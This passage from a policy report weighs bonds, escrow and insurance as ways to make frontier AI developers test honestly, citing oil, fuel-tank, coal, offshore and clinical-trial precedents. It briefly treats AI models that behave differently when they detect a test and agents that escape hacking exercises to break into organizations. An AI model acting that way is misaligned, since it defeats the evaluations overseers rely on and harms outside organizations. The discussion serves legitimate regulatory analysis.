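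A bond makes this conflict worse. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer and must decide whether the developer forfeits $100 million. The developer could offer to double the fee for 19 years and still spend less than it would forfeit. Illinois forbids auditors' fees that depend on the findings, which would stop a crude version of that deal, but a rule about fees can't stop a developer from hiring a different verifier the next year.

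The obvious remedy is to take the choice of assessor away from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies. An assessor's income would then no longer depend on pleasing one developer. If contributions were voluntary, the companies could still stop paying once the fund chose assessors they all disliked, so a law would probably have to make contributions compulsory.

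### The insurer as judge

Weil would rather give the verifier's job to an insurer. An insurer has more reason to be strict because it must pay the claims, while a lenient verifier may lose some reputation. The insurer could hire the same specialists, and the government would need only to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers have a mixed record as monitors, though, and their incentive to be strict weakens for the largest disasters. Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when a catastrophe would cost far more than it could pay. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks.

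Insurers are better at judging developers before an accident than after one, because they lose money if they are too lenient about which tests they cover but save money if they refuse to pay claims. An insurer could reasonably set the conditions for a test, but an arbitrator or court should decide the claims.

### What the judge needs to see

Whoever decides whether the money is lost needs evidence held by the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers now strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They want auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power. Especially sensitive material could stay on the developer's premises, where a few auditors would read it under a strict confidentiality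 agreement.

Better access for auditors reduces the penalty required in a bond. Tests use computing power, so an auditor could find unreported tests by comparing the computing records with the list of reported ones. If that raised the chance of uncovering a hidden defect from one in five to one in two, the extra penalty in the earlier example would fall from $400 million to $100 million.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An auditor today can sometimes show that a developer hid something, but can't certify that it hid nothing. A regulator holding a bond against concealment can therefore take the money when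 someone finds a concealed result, but it shouldn't treat a clean audit as proof of honesty when deciding on a refund.

Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when one no longer holds. A bond could follow the same rule. If a developer substantially changed a model after testing, the old report would no longer count, and releasing the new version would be treated as releasing an untested model.

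Tests may mislead even when the developer is honest and gives evaluators full access, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. It might avoid a harmful action in an obvious simulation but take it in a customer's network. The developer would then have passed without hiding anything, and the evaluator would have reported the results accurately. A regulator could partly address this by holding back some of the refund until evaluators had compared the model's behavior in tests with records of its behavior in real use. The developer should then lose money only if it withheld those records, not if the comparison turned out badly.

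## Whether money at stake makes firms more careful

The case for a testing bond assumes that a developer will take more care if carelessness could cost it money. That follows only if four things are true:

- The developer expects to lose the money if it breaks its duty.
- The loss is large compared with what the developer gains by hurrying.
- The developer can do something to reduce the risk.
- Someone outside the company can tell whether it did.

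No law has required frontier developers to provide financial assurance, so the evidence comes from other businesses. Economists have studied how oil drillers, gas stations and factories responded when governments made them post bonds or buy insurance. Some became much safer, and others took less care than before.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to post a bond. Private insurers sold the bonds, and according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), they based premiums on a company's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

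Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so nobody could choose a late one. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare operators that already needed a bond with those that did not yet need one. The results below come from its *Online Appendix*.

| Outcome | Change |
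|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of operators leaving the industry in a year | From 16.5% to 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of operators leaving in a year | From 7.0% to 7.1% |
| Smaller operators' leases passing to an unrelated company in a year | From 9.0% to 15.6% |
| Unplugged wells abandoned by departing operators | From about 16 a month to about 3 |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | Down by nearly a quarter |
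| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

Small operators that stayed in business produced about 5% less oil and gas once they needed a bond. Their output did not measurably drop when they renewed their licenses in other years.

Much of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. The American Economic Association reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market, and production moved to larger companies that followed the rules. A regulator should welcome this change, but it is weaker evidence that a bond makes a particular company more careful.

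The large operators barely reacted. Annual revenue in the top fifth ranged from about $1 million to more than $2 billion, while the smallest fifth earned less than $27,000. The state AI laws' heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, almost 500 times the cutoff for that top fifth. If the pattern carries over to AI developers, a bond would mostly affect small startups, as the judgment-proof model also predicts.

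The blowout figure needs some caution. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he compares the whole state before and after June 2001, which was nine months before any operator had to comply. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall to 51%. He also checked the other drilling rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. In UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, he calls financial assurance "an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries."

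### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Starting in 1988, federal rules required gas stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay for leaks, with coverage of at least $1 million each. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that paid for cleanups. Each fund charged every owner the same small fee, no matter how old or rusty their tanks were.

Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, a Cato Institute summary by the economists who studied the change, reports that one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

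*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared yearly leak rates in the three states at sites that stayed open throughout.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 8.08 | 3.51 | 57% |
| Illinois | 6.27 | 3.72 | 41% |
| Indiana | 6.04 | 3.84 | 36% |

Across all sites, Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch cut Michigan's leaks by more than 20% relative to its neighbors. That comes to over 3,000 leaks avoided in eight years and about $400 million saved in cleanup costs.

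Owners in all three states had someone to pay for their leaks throughout, so the guarantee of payment can't explain the difference. Michigan was the only state where a risky tank began to cost its owner more than a safe one. Escrow and capital requirements for AI developers are more like the old state funds, because a developer pays the same each year to keep the money aside, however carefully it tests.

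Michigan stations had a small incentive to replace old tanks early. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved a station about $3,300 in premiums, more than the study's estimated cost of about $2,700. Michigan stations that stayed open cut their number of tanks by 16%. They had no more tanks over 20 years old than before, while the number of these tanks per station rose by 31% in Illinois and 15% in Indiana.

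Michigan started with more old tanks than its neighbors. A federal deadline in 1998 forced owners in every state to upgrade or close the worst ones, so part of Michigan's faster improvement may have come from having more to replace.

Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks. Yin and colleagues can't rule this out but think it unlikely. The fine for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, and Michigan and Illinois inspected 30% to 40% of sites each year. Regulators also checked the soil whenever an owner removed a tank. An AI developer could hide problems more easily, because it keeps the only full record of most of its tests, while a leak stays in the ground until somebody finds it.

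Gas station owners also had a known remedy, a double-walled fiberglass tank, and an insurer could confirm that they had bought one. Some precautions in AI testing are similar. An insurer could have asked for proof that the hacking exercises Irregular built for Anthropic had no internet connection, and a simple check would have prevented the break-ins that followed.

AI developers can't buy a safeguard against dangers that appear after release the way a tank owner can buy a double-walled tank. Trout and colleagues report that AI agents are becoming more capable faster than they are becoming reliable, and that the worst incidents are getting more severe. A developer may want to reduce those risks but not know how. Financial pressure could still lead it to delay a release or fund more research.

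### Insurance that made factories less careful

Chinese regions introduced environmental liability insurance at different times, and *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared companies in regions that had adopted it with companies in regions that had not. Insurance significantly reduced companies' efforts to treat water pollution, the opposite of what most American studies found. The reduction was smaller where regulators supervised companies strictly.

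By contrast, *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026) found that violations fell by 0.48 per factory a year, or 72%, when Shenzhen required electroplating and circuit board factories to buy pollution liability insurance. The study compared these factories with other industries in the city and with a neighboring city that had no such rule.

Only about half the Shenzhen factories bought the insurance, but insured and uninsured factories both committed fewer violations, probably because managers expected future premiums to depend on their record. In an earlier version by Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024), insured factories committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones, so the cover itself seems to have undone a little of the gain.

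The two results are compatible. Insurance weakens the incentive to take care unless the premium or a regulator makes up for it. An AI insurance mandate with flat premiums and no inspections could make developers less careful than they are now, when they have to pay for most serious accidents themselves.

In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) found that small tank owners could escape fines for leaks by going bankrupt, and that firms ignored rules requiring them to manage the risk. They argue that insurance can lead firms to take the right amount of care even where fines and rules fail.

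### When a regulator can't afford to take the money

A company has little reason to fear losing its bond if the regulator is afraid to collect it. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes how this happened in West Virginia, where one surety, Indemnity National, backs about 70% of the state's coal cleanup bonds, worth $620 million.

In 2020, a large mine operator called ERP Environmental Fund laid off its workforce. Indemnity had guaranteed ERP's cleanup, but state officials concluded that collecting on the bonds would probably bankrupt Indemnity, which also guaranteed most other mines. The state never pursued the money.

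Companies can also avoid the event that triggers a payment. Macey and colleagues found that many wells owned by Diversified Energy seem to produce just enough gas to avoid being classed as idle, which postpones the cost of plugging them. Financially stronger companies can sell their old wells to weaker ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after they change hands.

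The AI industry could easily have the same problem as West Virginia. Only a handful of companies would need cover for frontier testing, so one insurer might end up backing all of them. If a regulator's claim against one developer would bankrupt that insurer, the others would lose their cover and might have to stop work. Officials would be under heavy pressure not to pursue the claim.

A regulator could avoid this by capping how much of the market one insurer may cover, or by requiring enough capital to survive the largest claim. Cash in escrow would be safer than any surety for a bond against dishonest testing.

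### Can insurers do a regulator's job?

Michigan's experience is good evidence that insurers can reduce harm by controlling how their customers behave, which legal scholars call regulation by insurance. Trout reviews the long dispute over how often this happens.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case that insurance can make firms more careful in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that an insurer has to judge which safety measures are worthwhile, as a regulator does, and work out who caused an accident, as a court does. Summarizing the evidence for this view, Trout cites insurers that enforced private safety codes, audited customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. American auto insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout and colleagues add that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories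 in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity.

*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, 2022) challenges the claim that insurers reliably make their customers more careful. By Trout's account, the critics point to insurers that failed to do so, failed to cooperate with each other, or set prices too low to win business. Some insurers encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often and whether a government can count on it.

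Cyber insurance is a worrying example for AI, and *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, draws on it. Trout also cites their work with Daniel Woods on how insurers have at times helped customers argue their way out of liability. Trout notes that several traditional insurers discovered in the 2010s that they had been covering cyber losses.

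Trout and colleagues think the same thing is happening with AI. Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in ordinary policies, where it goes unnoticed and unpriced. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers can't reward care with a lower premium if they don't know they are covering the risk, so for now AI insurance looks more like Michigan's old state fund than the private cover that replaced it.

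Trout replies to the critics that insurance makes companies more careful only when something else is already making them careless and the insurer can correct it. He expects this most often with rare, very large accidents that hurt strangers. Customers can punish a company for an unsafe product, and companies quickly learn to be careful from frequent accidents, but neither works well against a disaster that has never happened.

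Insurers are also used to planning for rare, large losses. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability, so they have to prepare for losses expected about once in 200 years.

Trout would have one specialized insurer cover the few leading developers, so it would have no rival to undercut. He would also make developers liable regardless of fault, which leaves customers and insurers less to argue about. But having one insurer for the whole industry is what stopped West Virginia from collecting, so Trout's plan depends heavily on his other condition, that the insurer have a strong credit rating.

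His framework is a fair guide to where insurance might help, but he doesn't estimate how much. The Michigan study measured the effect of insurance on a well-understood danger that insurers could price using a tank's age, and they have no such simple measure for AI yet.

### The race between developers

A bond also has to outweigh the gain from launching first. By the earlier estimate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue might gain $5 million by launching a week sooner. For a company with $20 billion, the same proportion is $200 million, so skipping tests to save four weeks would gain it $800 million. If regulators caught one skipped test in four, the forfeit would have to exceed $3.2 billion to make skipping unprofitable on average. The fuel tank premiums worked because $3,300 was more than the $2,700 a station gained by waiting. A $100 million bond would be far too small for a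 leading AI developer.

Releasing a model first may be worth far more than a few weeks of revenue, since early customers tend to stay and their payments fund the next model. Trout thinks the race to be first pushes developers to spend on capability at the expense of safety. High upfront costs also discourage safety research. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the developer that caused it would bear only part of the loss.

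Trout concedes that a fairly priced premium would not change the race by itself, because developers would still find capability research more profitable than safety research. He thinks an insurer could help by setting conditions. An insurer that covered several rivals would not care which won, and it could require the same precautions from all of them. It could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Trout claims only that this would guarantee a minimum level of safety.

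A regulator could use a bond to impose the same conditions on every developer. Each developer might gladly spend an extra month on testing if it knew its rivals had to do so too. Most of that benefit would come from the common rule, and the money would mainly discourage developers from breaking it.

### What a founder believes

Trout doubts whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act differently with $20 billion locked away in cash. That depends partly on how likely they think a disaster is, since a founder who thinks one is almost impossible won't worry much about losing the money.

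The earlier example of a $100 billion accident shows how much a developer's belief about the risk matters. In that example, a $100 million precaution halves a 1% yearly risk of the accident. Suppose the law forced a developer with $10 billion to raise another $20 billion and keep it in cash. The developer would then have $30 billion to lose, so the precaution would cut its expected losses by $150 million a year and be worth buying.

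If the founder thinks the yearly risk is really 0.1%, the precaution seems to save only $15 million, and the company won't buy it. Holding the cash would still cost $2.2 billion a year at the 11-point gap between bond and investment returns used earlier for escrow, but the company would pay that whether it was careful or not.

Overconfidence of this kind is probably common. Trout cites research showing that people tend to neglect very unlikely disasters, and that older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes handle such risks better. AI companies are young, and their founders have mostly been rewarded for taking big risks.

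Insurance partly solves this problem because the insurer sets the price by its own estimate of the risk. Suppose the developer must buy $20 billion of cover instead of putting up cash. An insurer that accepts the 1% estimate would charge at least $200 million a year and halve the premium for developers that take the precaution. The discount alone would pay for the precaution, whatever the founder believes about the risk.

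No insurer would sell that much cover today. Trout thinks the market could supply a policy of roughly $500 million at most. At his rates, that policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, so even a full refund of the premium would not pay for a $100 million precaution. A refund could easily pay for cheaper ones, such as isolating hacking tests from the internet or having someone watch them around the clock.

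### Costs that arrive before the accident

Supporters of financial assurance can reply that it puts pressure on companies well before any lawsuit, because a premium is due this year and a company without the required cover may not be allowed to operate. Trout makes the related point that managers, who often hold a job for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, have little reason to prevent a disaster that will probably happen, if it ever does, under someone else.

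The Texas results support this. Operators were unusually likely to sell their leases in the month their license came up for renewal and the two months before it, although the cost of cleaning up the wells could have been years away. The Shenzhen factories also seem to have improved their conduct because they expected to pay premiums, though many were not yet paying them.

Refusing permission to launch is especially effective against a company racing its competitors. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue could not launch without insurance, and its insurer required the $100 million precaution first, each week of refusal would cost the developer about $200 million. The precaution would pay for itself by avoiding half a week of delay. Even a founder who didn't believe in the disaster would have reason to take the precaution, because the delay would be certain.

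A regulator could do the same without an insurer, by refusing to let a developer start its next large test until it had fixed the problems found in the last one. The federal government has already held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so developers have some reason to take the threat seriously. An insurer would add expertise and have its own money at stake, but its staff can be shortsighted too. Trout notes that underwriters may sell risky policies now and leave the losses to their successors.

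Unlike a bond, the power to refuse a release can keep a safe model off the market if the insurer or official is too cautious, which lets competitors in countries without the rule gain ground. Developers would press hard for exceptions, and an insurer that depended on a few very large customers would find it difficult to turn them down.

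## Cleanup bonds: a sum based on the cost of the work

Like mining regulators, regulators of waste sites and wells mostly base the amount of financial assurance on what it would cost to hire someone else to finish the job. They don't have to judge how careful the company is or how likely an accident is.

### Coal mines

Congress applied this rule to coal in the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*, in the online federal code (eCFR), sets out the regulations under that act. The mining company submits a plan for restoring the land, with its own estimate of the cost. The regulator, usually a state agency, then sets the bond, taking into account the terrain, the water and how hard it will be to regrow plants. The bond must be large enough for the regulator to complete the plan itself, and at least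 $10,000 per permit. The company can't disturb the land until the regulator accepts the bond.

The regulator adjusts the amount as the mine grows or costs change, and returns the money in stages. The company can get 60% back once it has refilled and regraded the land and controlled the drainage. It can get more once plants are established, but the regulator keeps enough to pay a third party to replant. The regulator holds the rest until the company has met every requirement and a waiting period, usually five or ten years, has passed. People whose interests a refund would harm can object and ask for a hearing.

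If the company defaults, the regulator can collect the bond and must spend it on that site. The surety may offer to do the work instead. The company still owes any shortfall, and the regulator returns any surplus.

A mining company must also carry separate liability insurance for accidents, with coverage of at least $300,000 per accident and $500,000 in total. These minimums are the same for mines of all sizes, although the regulator is supposed to require enough coverage to compensate anyone the mine injures.

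### Hazardous waste sites

The federal hazardous waste rules are more specific about the estimate. The owner of a site that treats, stores or disposes of hazardous waste must estimate what closing it would cost at the most expensive point in its life, for example when a landfill has its largest area open. The estimate must use the price a third party would charge, because a bankrupt owner's staff won't be there to do the work cheaply. The owner can't subtract what it hopes to earn by selling leftover equipment or materials, and must update the figure for inflation every year. Landfill owners must also cover the cost of monitoring and maintaining the site after closure, normally for 30 years.

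Accident cover is again a flat amount, which doesn't depend on how much waste a site holds or how many people live nearby. The owner must be able to pay $1 million for each sudden accident, such as an explosion, and $2 million a year in total. Owners of landfills and similar sites must be able to pay a further $3 million per accident and $6 million a year for gradual leaks. EPA chose these figures in the early 1980s.

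### A worked estimate

Suppose an operator has ten oil wells on one federal lease. The Bureau of Land Management, which regulates drilling on federal land, estimates on its *Oil and Gas Bonding* page that plugging a well and restoring the surface costs taxpayers $71,000 on average. The 10% contingency and 3% inflation below are illustrative.

| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Plug ten wells and restore the surface, at $71,000 each | $710,000 |
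| Add 10% for contingencies | $781,000 |
| Add 3% inflation a year for five years | $905,000 |

The contingency covers unexpected costs, such as those of a corroded well that takes twice as long to plug. The inflation allowance is included because the regulator may not need the money for years. A full estimate would also include the regulator's cost of hiring and supervising a contractor.

Cleaning up a particular well can cost far more or less than the average. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, cites figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that range from $20,000 to $145,000 per well, with an extreme case of $603,000. Depth and location explain much of the difference, and a regulator can check both before setting the bond.

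### Federal oil and gas wells

Federal law requires an adequate bond before drilling starts, but for decades the Bureau of Land Management used flat minimums that didn't depend on the number of wells. The operator in the example could have posted $10,000, about 1% of the estimated cost. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that the bureau had not raised the minimums since the 1950s and 1960s, and that most bonds were at the minimum. Bonds averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than in 2008.

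GAO judged that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells were too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered. Those bonds covered 99.5% of the wells, according to House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Chair Grijalva, Rep. Lowenthal Release GAO Report on Taxpayer Exposure*. Such a small bond also gives an operator little reason to do the work. Petroleum News quotes GAO's warning that operators may not clean up promptly when the work costs more than they would get back from the bond. At the averages above, an operator that forfeits a $2,122 bond instead of spending $71,000 on cleanup saves almost $69,000.

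When an operator abandons a well and the bond is too small, the well becomes "orphaned" and the government has to pay for the cleanup. The bureau identified 89 new orphaned wells between July 2017 and April 2019. The problem is much larger on state and private land. In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress appropriated about $4.7 billion for orphaned wells, only $250 million of it for federal land. At $71,000 a well, the whole amount would plug about 66,000 wells.

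In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bond amounts and abolished nationwide bonds, which had let a company cover all its federal wells with a single bond. The bureau's stated aim in *Fluid Mineral Leases and Leasing Process* (2024) was to keep the public from paying for cleanup. Taxpayers for Common Sense reported that, by the bureau's count, the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells, at $671 per well.

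| Minimum bond covering | Before the 2024 rule | 2024 rule | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| All leases in one state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| All federal leases | $150,000 | Abolished | $150,000, if restored |

The bureau based the 2024 amounts on inflation and the cost of cleaning up the median number of wells on a bond. A lease bond would cover the cleanup of about two average wells, and a statewide bond about seven. The bond for the operator with ten wells on one lease would still be about $755,000 short unless the bureau used its power to demand more.

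The Trump administration is moving to reverse the increase. The bureau gave companies an extra year, until June 2027, to bring existing statewide bonds up to $500,000 (*BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*). In June 2026, it proposed going back to the old minimums and asked whether to restore nationwide bonds (*Oil and Gas Leasing*, 2026). The comment period closed on August 24.

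The bureau argues that high minimums tie up money companies could spend on drilling, and that sureties demand collateral and high premiums from small operators. It acknowledges that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up. To offset this, it would review every bond at least once every five years and require full cover from operators that have left more than half their wells idle.

Individual reviews could set better amounts than any flat minimum, because reviewers can consider the number of wells a bond covers and their condition. But most bonds stayed at the minimum even though the bureau could raise them. It has since tightened its review policy, and how well that works will depend largely on whether its staff demand more from struggling companies. The bureau is probably right that small operators find higher bonds hardest to afford, but the small drillers that left the Texas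 market after the state required bonds had the worst environmental records.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

A correctly calculated bond still gives little protection if it is backed only by the company that owes the work. The coal rules let regulators accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, if the company has operated for at least five years and meets a financial test. It must have either a credit rating of A or higher, or limited debts and at least one of two assets: $10 million of tangible net worth or $20 million of fixed assets. Its self-bonds can't exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

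The three largest American coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. They had $2.3 billion in self-bonds, according to *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding*, a report by WORC, which campaigns against the practice. Under the limit of 25% of tangible net worth, they would have needed a combined net worth of at least $9.2 billion, measured the same way, to qualify for that much.

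A company that stops passing the financial tests for self-bonding has to post another kind of bond within 90 days or stop mining. But by then it usually has little cash and can find few sureties willing to back it, and ordering it to stop would cut off its income. In Alpha's bankruptcy, Wyoming settled for a priority claim of about $61 million, although the company had self-bonded $411 million of cleanup.

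All three companies reorganized and kept mining, so taxpayers did not have to pay for $2.3 billion of cleanup. Regulators also came to rely less on self-bonds. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* put the national total of self-bonds at $3.86 billion during the industry's slump. By 2017, regulators held about $10.2 billion of assurance for coal cleanup, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). Only $1.2 billion of it was self-bonds, Courthouse News reported.

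Alpha had also insured itself for benefits owed to miners with black lung disease, and those costs did fall on a public fund. Alpha had posted $12 million of collateral, but GAO estimated that its bankruptcy transferred $494 million of obligations to the fund. In its 2018 report on coal cleanup, GAO suggested that Congress consider ending self-bonding for mines. Congress had passed no such law by February 2026, according to GAO.

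An AI regulator would also be tempted to let the richest developers guarantee their own obligations. The coal companies were the biggest in their industry, but they failed within months of each other because the same slump hit them all. A collapse in AI investment could similarly weaken several developers at once.

### Offshore platforms

Companies that drill in federal waters must eventually plug their wells and remove their platforms and pipelines. The government waived extra assurance for companies that looked financially strong. As a result, bonds and other assurance covered less than 8% of an estimated $38.2 billion in cleanup costs, GAO found in 2015. By June 2023 the government held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds against costs of $40 billion to $70 billion, according to gCaptain's *Interior Department's Poor Oversight of Offshore Decommissioning Increases Risks, Government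 Report Finds*. More than 30 offshore companies have gone bankrupt since 2009.

A 2024 rule would have required another $6.9 billion of assurance. Several states and industry groups sued, and the case has been on hold since April 2025 while the Interior Department reconsiders the rule. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), which the department published in March, would cut the requirement by about $6.2 billion. The bureau had not yet demanded the additional assurance under the 2024 rule.

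The proposal would exempt companies with a credit rating of BB− or higher, three steps below the current threshold of BBB−. It would also exempt a company if a previous owner of the lease has a good enough rating, because previous owners remain liable for cleanup obligations that arose before they sold. IPAA (2026), an oil producers' association, and its allies argue that this liability already protected taxpayers from almost all the cost, and that the 2024 rule willfully ignored it.

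That argument has some force, since many old leases once belonged to large oil companies that can pay. But the ocean bureau says losses from bankruptcies have grown recently because of leases with no previous owner to pursue. A previous owner's liability also does little to make the present owner careful. If Chevron would have to pay for a small company's abandoned platform, the small company has less reason to save for removing it.

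The third change would lower the required chance that the money covers the full cost of the work from 70%, under the 2024 rule, to 50%. The government estimates a range of costs for each facility from what companies report spending. Across all offshore facilities, the 70% estimate comes to about $41 billion and the 50% estimate to about $35 billion. The higher estimate is only about 17% more because companies have removed enough platforms to know roughly what it costs.

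Under the lower figure, about half the bonds would be too small for the facilities they cover. Bonds that were too large wouldn't make up the shortfalls, because money left over from one company's bond normally belongs to that company or its surety.

### EPA's decision on hardrock mines

Hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold and copper, can contaminate rivers and groundwater for decades. The 1980 Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of hazardous sites, required EPA to make certain types of facilities show that they could pay for releases of hazardous substances. EPA did little to carry out this requirement until environmental groups went to court. In January 2017 the agency proposed requiring financial assurance from hardrock mines, in amounts based on features such as the area of their open pits and waste rock.

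EPA abandoned the proposal in February 2018, saying that modern mining practices and existing state and federal programs had reduced the risk enough. Environmental groups sued, arguing that EPA should have considered the danger to health and the environment. EPA had interpreted the law as focusing on the risk that taxpayers would have to pay for cleanup, and in July 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld that interpretation as reasonable.

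Other rules still require hardrock mines on federal land to post bonds for restoring the land. EPA's abandoned proposal was aimed mainly at pollution that might not happen, which made it easier for the agency to say that the risk was too low to require assurance. A law telling an AI regulator to require assurance where the risk warrants it could also lead to no requirement, because the regulator could conclude that developers' existing practices were good enough. Congress could prevent this by naming the companies covered and setting a deadline and a minimum amount itself.

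### Why accidents are harder to cost

A mine will almost certainly need restoring, and contractors can price the work from the plans. Setting a sum for an accident is harder because it may never happen, and nobody can say in advance how many people it would hurt.

Applied to accidents, the offshore method can produce a bond of zero. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident during testing. The smallest sum with a 70% chance of covering that year's losses is zero, because there is a 99% chance of no accident. A bond equal to the average yearly loss, $10 million, would pay for only 1% of the damage if the accident happened. Full coverage would take a $1 billion bond, and even that assumes the regulator knew the size of the accident beforehand.

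The Deepwater Horizon disaster showed that an amount set by law can be far from the actual loss. In April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers and spilling oil for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the company responsible for an offshore well to pay the full cost of removing the oil, but capped its liability for other damage at $75 million. The cap didn't apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. Offshore operators had to prove in advance that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on how much oil they might spill.

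BP waived the cap. In its 2016 settlement with the federal government and five states, it agreed to pay $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources alone, which is 108 times the cap. It paid roughly $65 billion in total, including cleanup, fines and payments to businesses. Victims received most of this money because BP was wealthy enough to pay it, since the largest required proof of funds would have covered less than 2% of the natural resource damage. The government has since raised the cap to about $168 million to keep up with inflation, but the cap still isn't based on the cost of a major spill.

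### Applying the method to AI testing

Of the three duties that money could secure in AI testing, only honest testing resembles cleanup, and only the work of funding and completing the evaluations. A regulator could set the bond by listing the required tests, asking outside evaluators what they would charge to run them, and adding a contingency for repeating any that went wrong. It could return the money in stages, as coal regulators do. For example, the developer might get 60% back when it finished the tests and the rest after a reviewer had checked the records.

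Suppose the tests would cost $3 million and the regulator adds a 20% contingency, for a bond of $3.6 million. That would be enough to finish the tests if the developer ran out of money halfway. But it would not stop a solvent developer from skipping them. A mine operator that abandons its site saves only about the cost of the cleanup, while a developer that skips tests also gains from launching early. The regulator would still need a separate, larger penalty for skipped tests.

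An outside evaluator finishing the tests would also need the model, the computers to run it and often the developer's help, so the bond would have to come with a legal duty to provide these even if the developer went bankrupt. The list of tests may also grow, because more tests are usually needed after a worrying result. A regulator might therefore want a larger contingency than it would for a coal mine, and the right to raise the bond during testing.

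The cost-based method doesn't work for test accidents because a regulator can't know how many organizations an escaped agent will break into. It could estimate the cost of replacing one organization's stolen credentials and rebuilding its servers, much as it estimates the cost of plugging a well, but with wells it also knows how many the operator has.

It works even less well for dangers that testing missed. The regulator would have to estimate the harm from a danger nobody had found, and the developer could argue, as EPA did for hardrock mines, that its current practices had already made the risk small.

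## Clinical trial insurance: a sum for each person at risk

A legislature can set the insurance required for a clinical trial as a sum per participant, so that the total grows with the size of the trial. Regulators know how many people will take the drug. They can't estimate the cost of an accident as they can the cost of plugging a well, because nobody knows in advance what a new drug will do to the first people who take it.

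Clinical trials are the closest legal model for paying for harm done by a test. The insurance covers injuries that the test causes before the product goes on sale. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) can identify every participant, and each has agreed to take part after hearing about the risks. An ethics committee of doctors, scientists and laypeople reviews the plan and usually checks the insurance before the first dose.

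### The rules and the sums

Article 76 of the EU's clinical trial law, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), requires every member state to have a system for compensating injured participants. The system can be "insurance, a guarantee, or a similar arrangement," as long as it suits the nature and extent of the risk. The sponsor uses the system of the country where the trial takes place. The article sets no amount. Sponsors need not buy extra cover for low-intervention trials, which mostly study approved drugs in their usual uses, if existing arrangements would pay.

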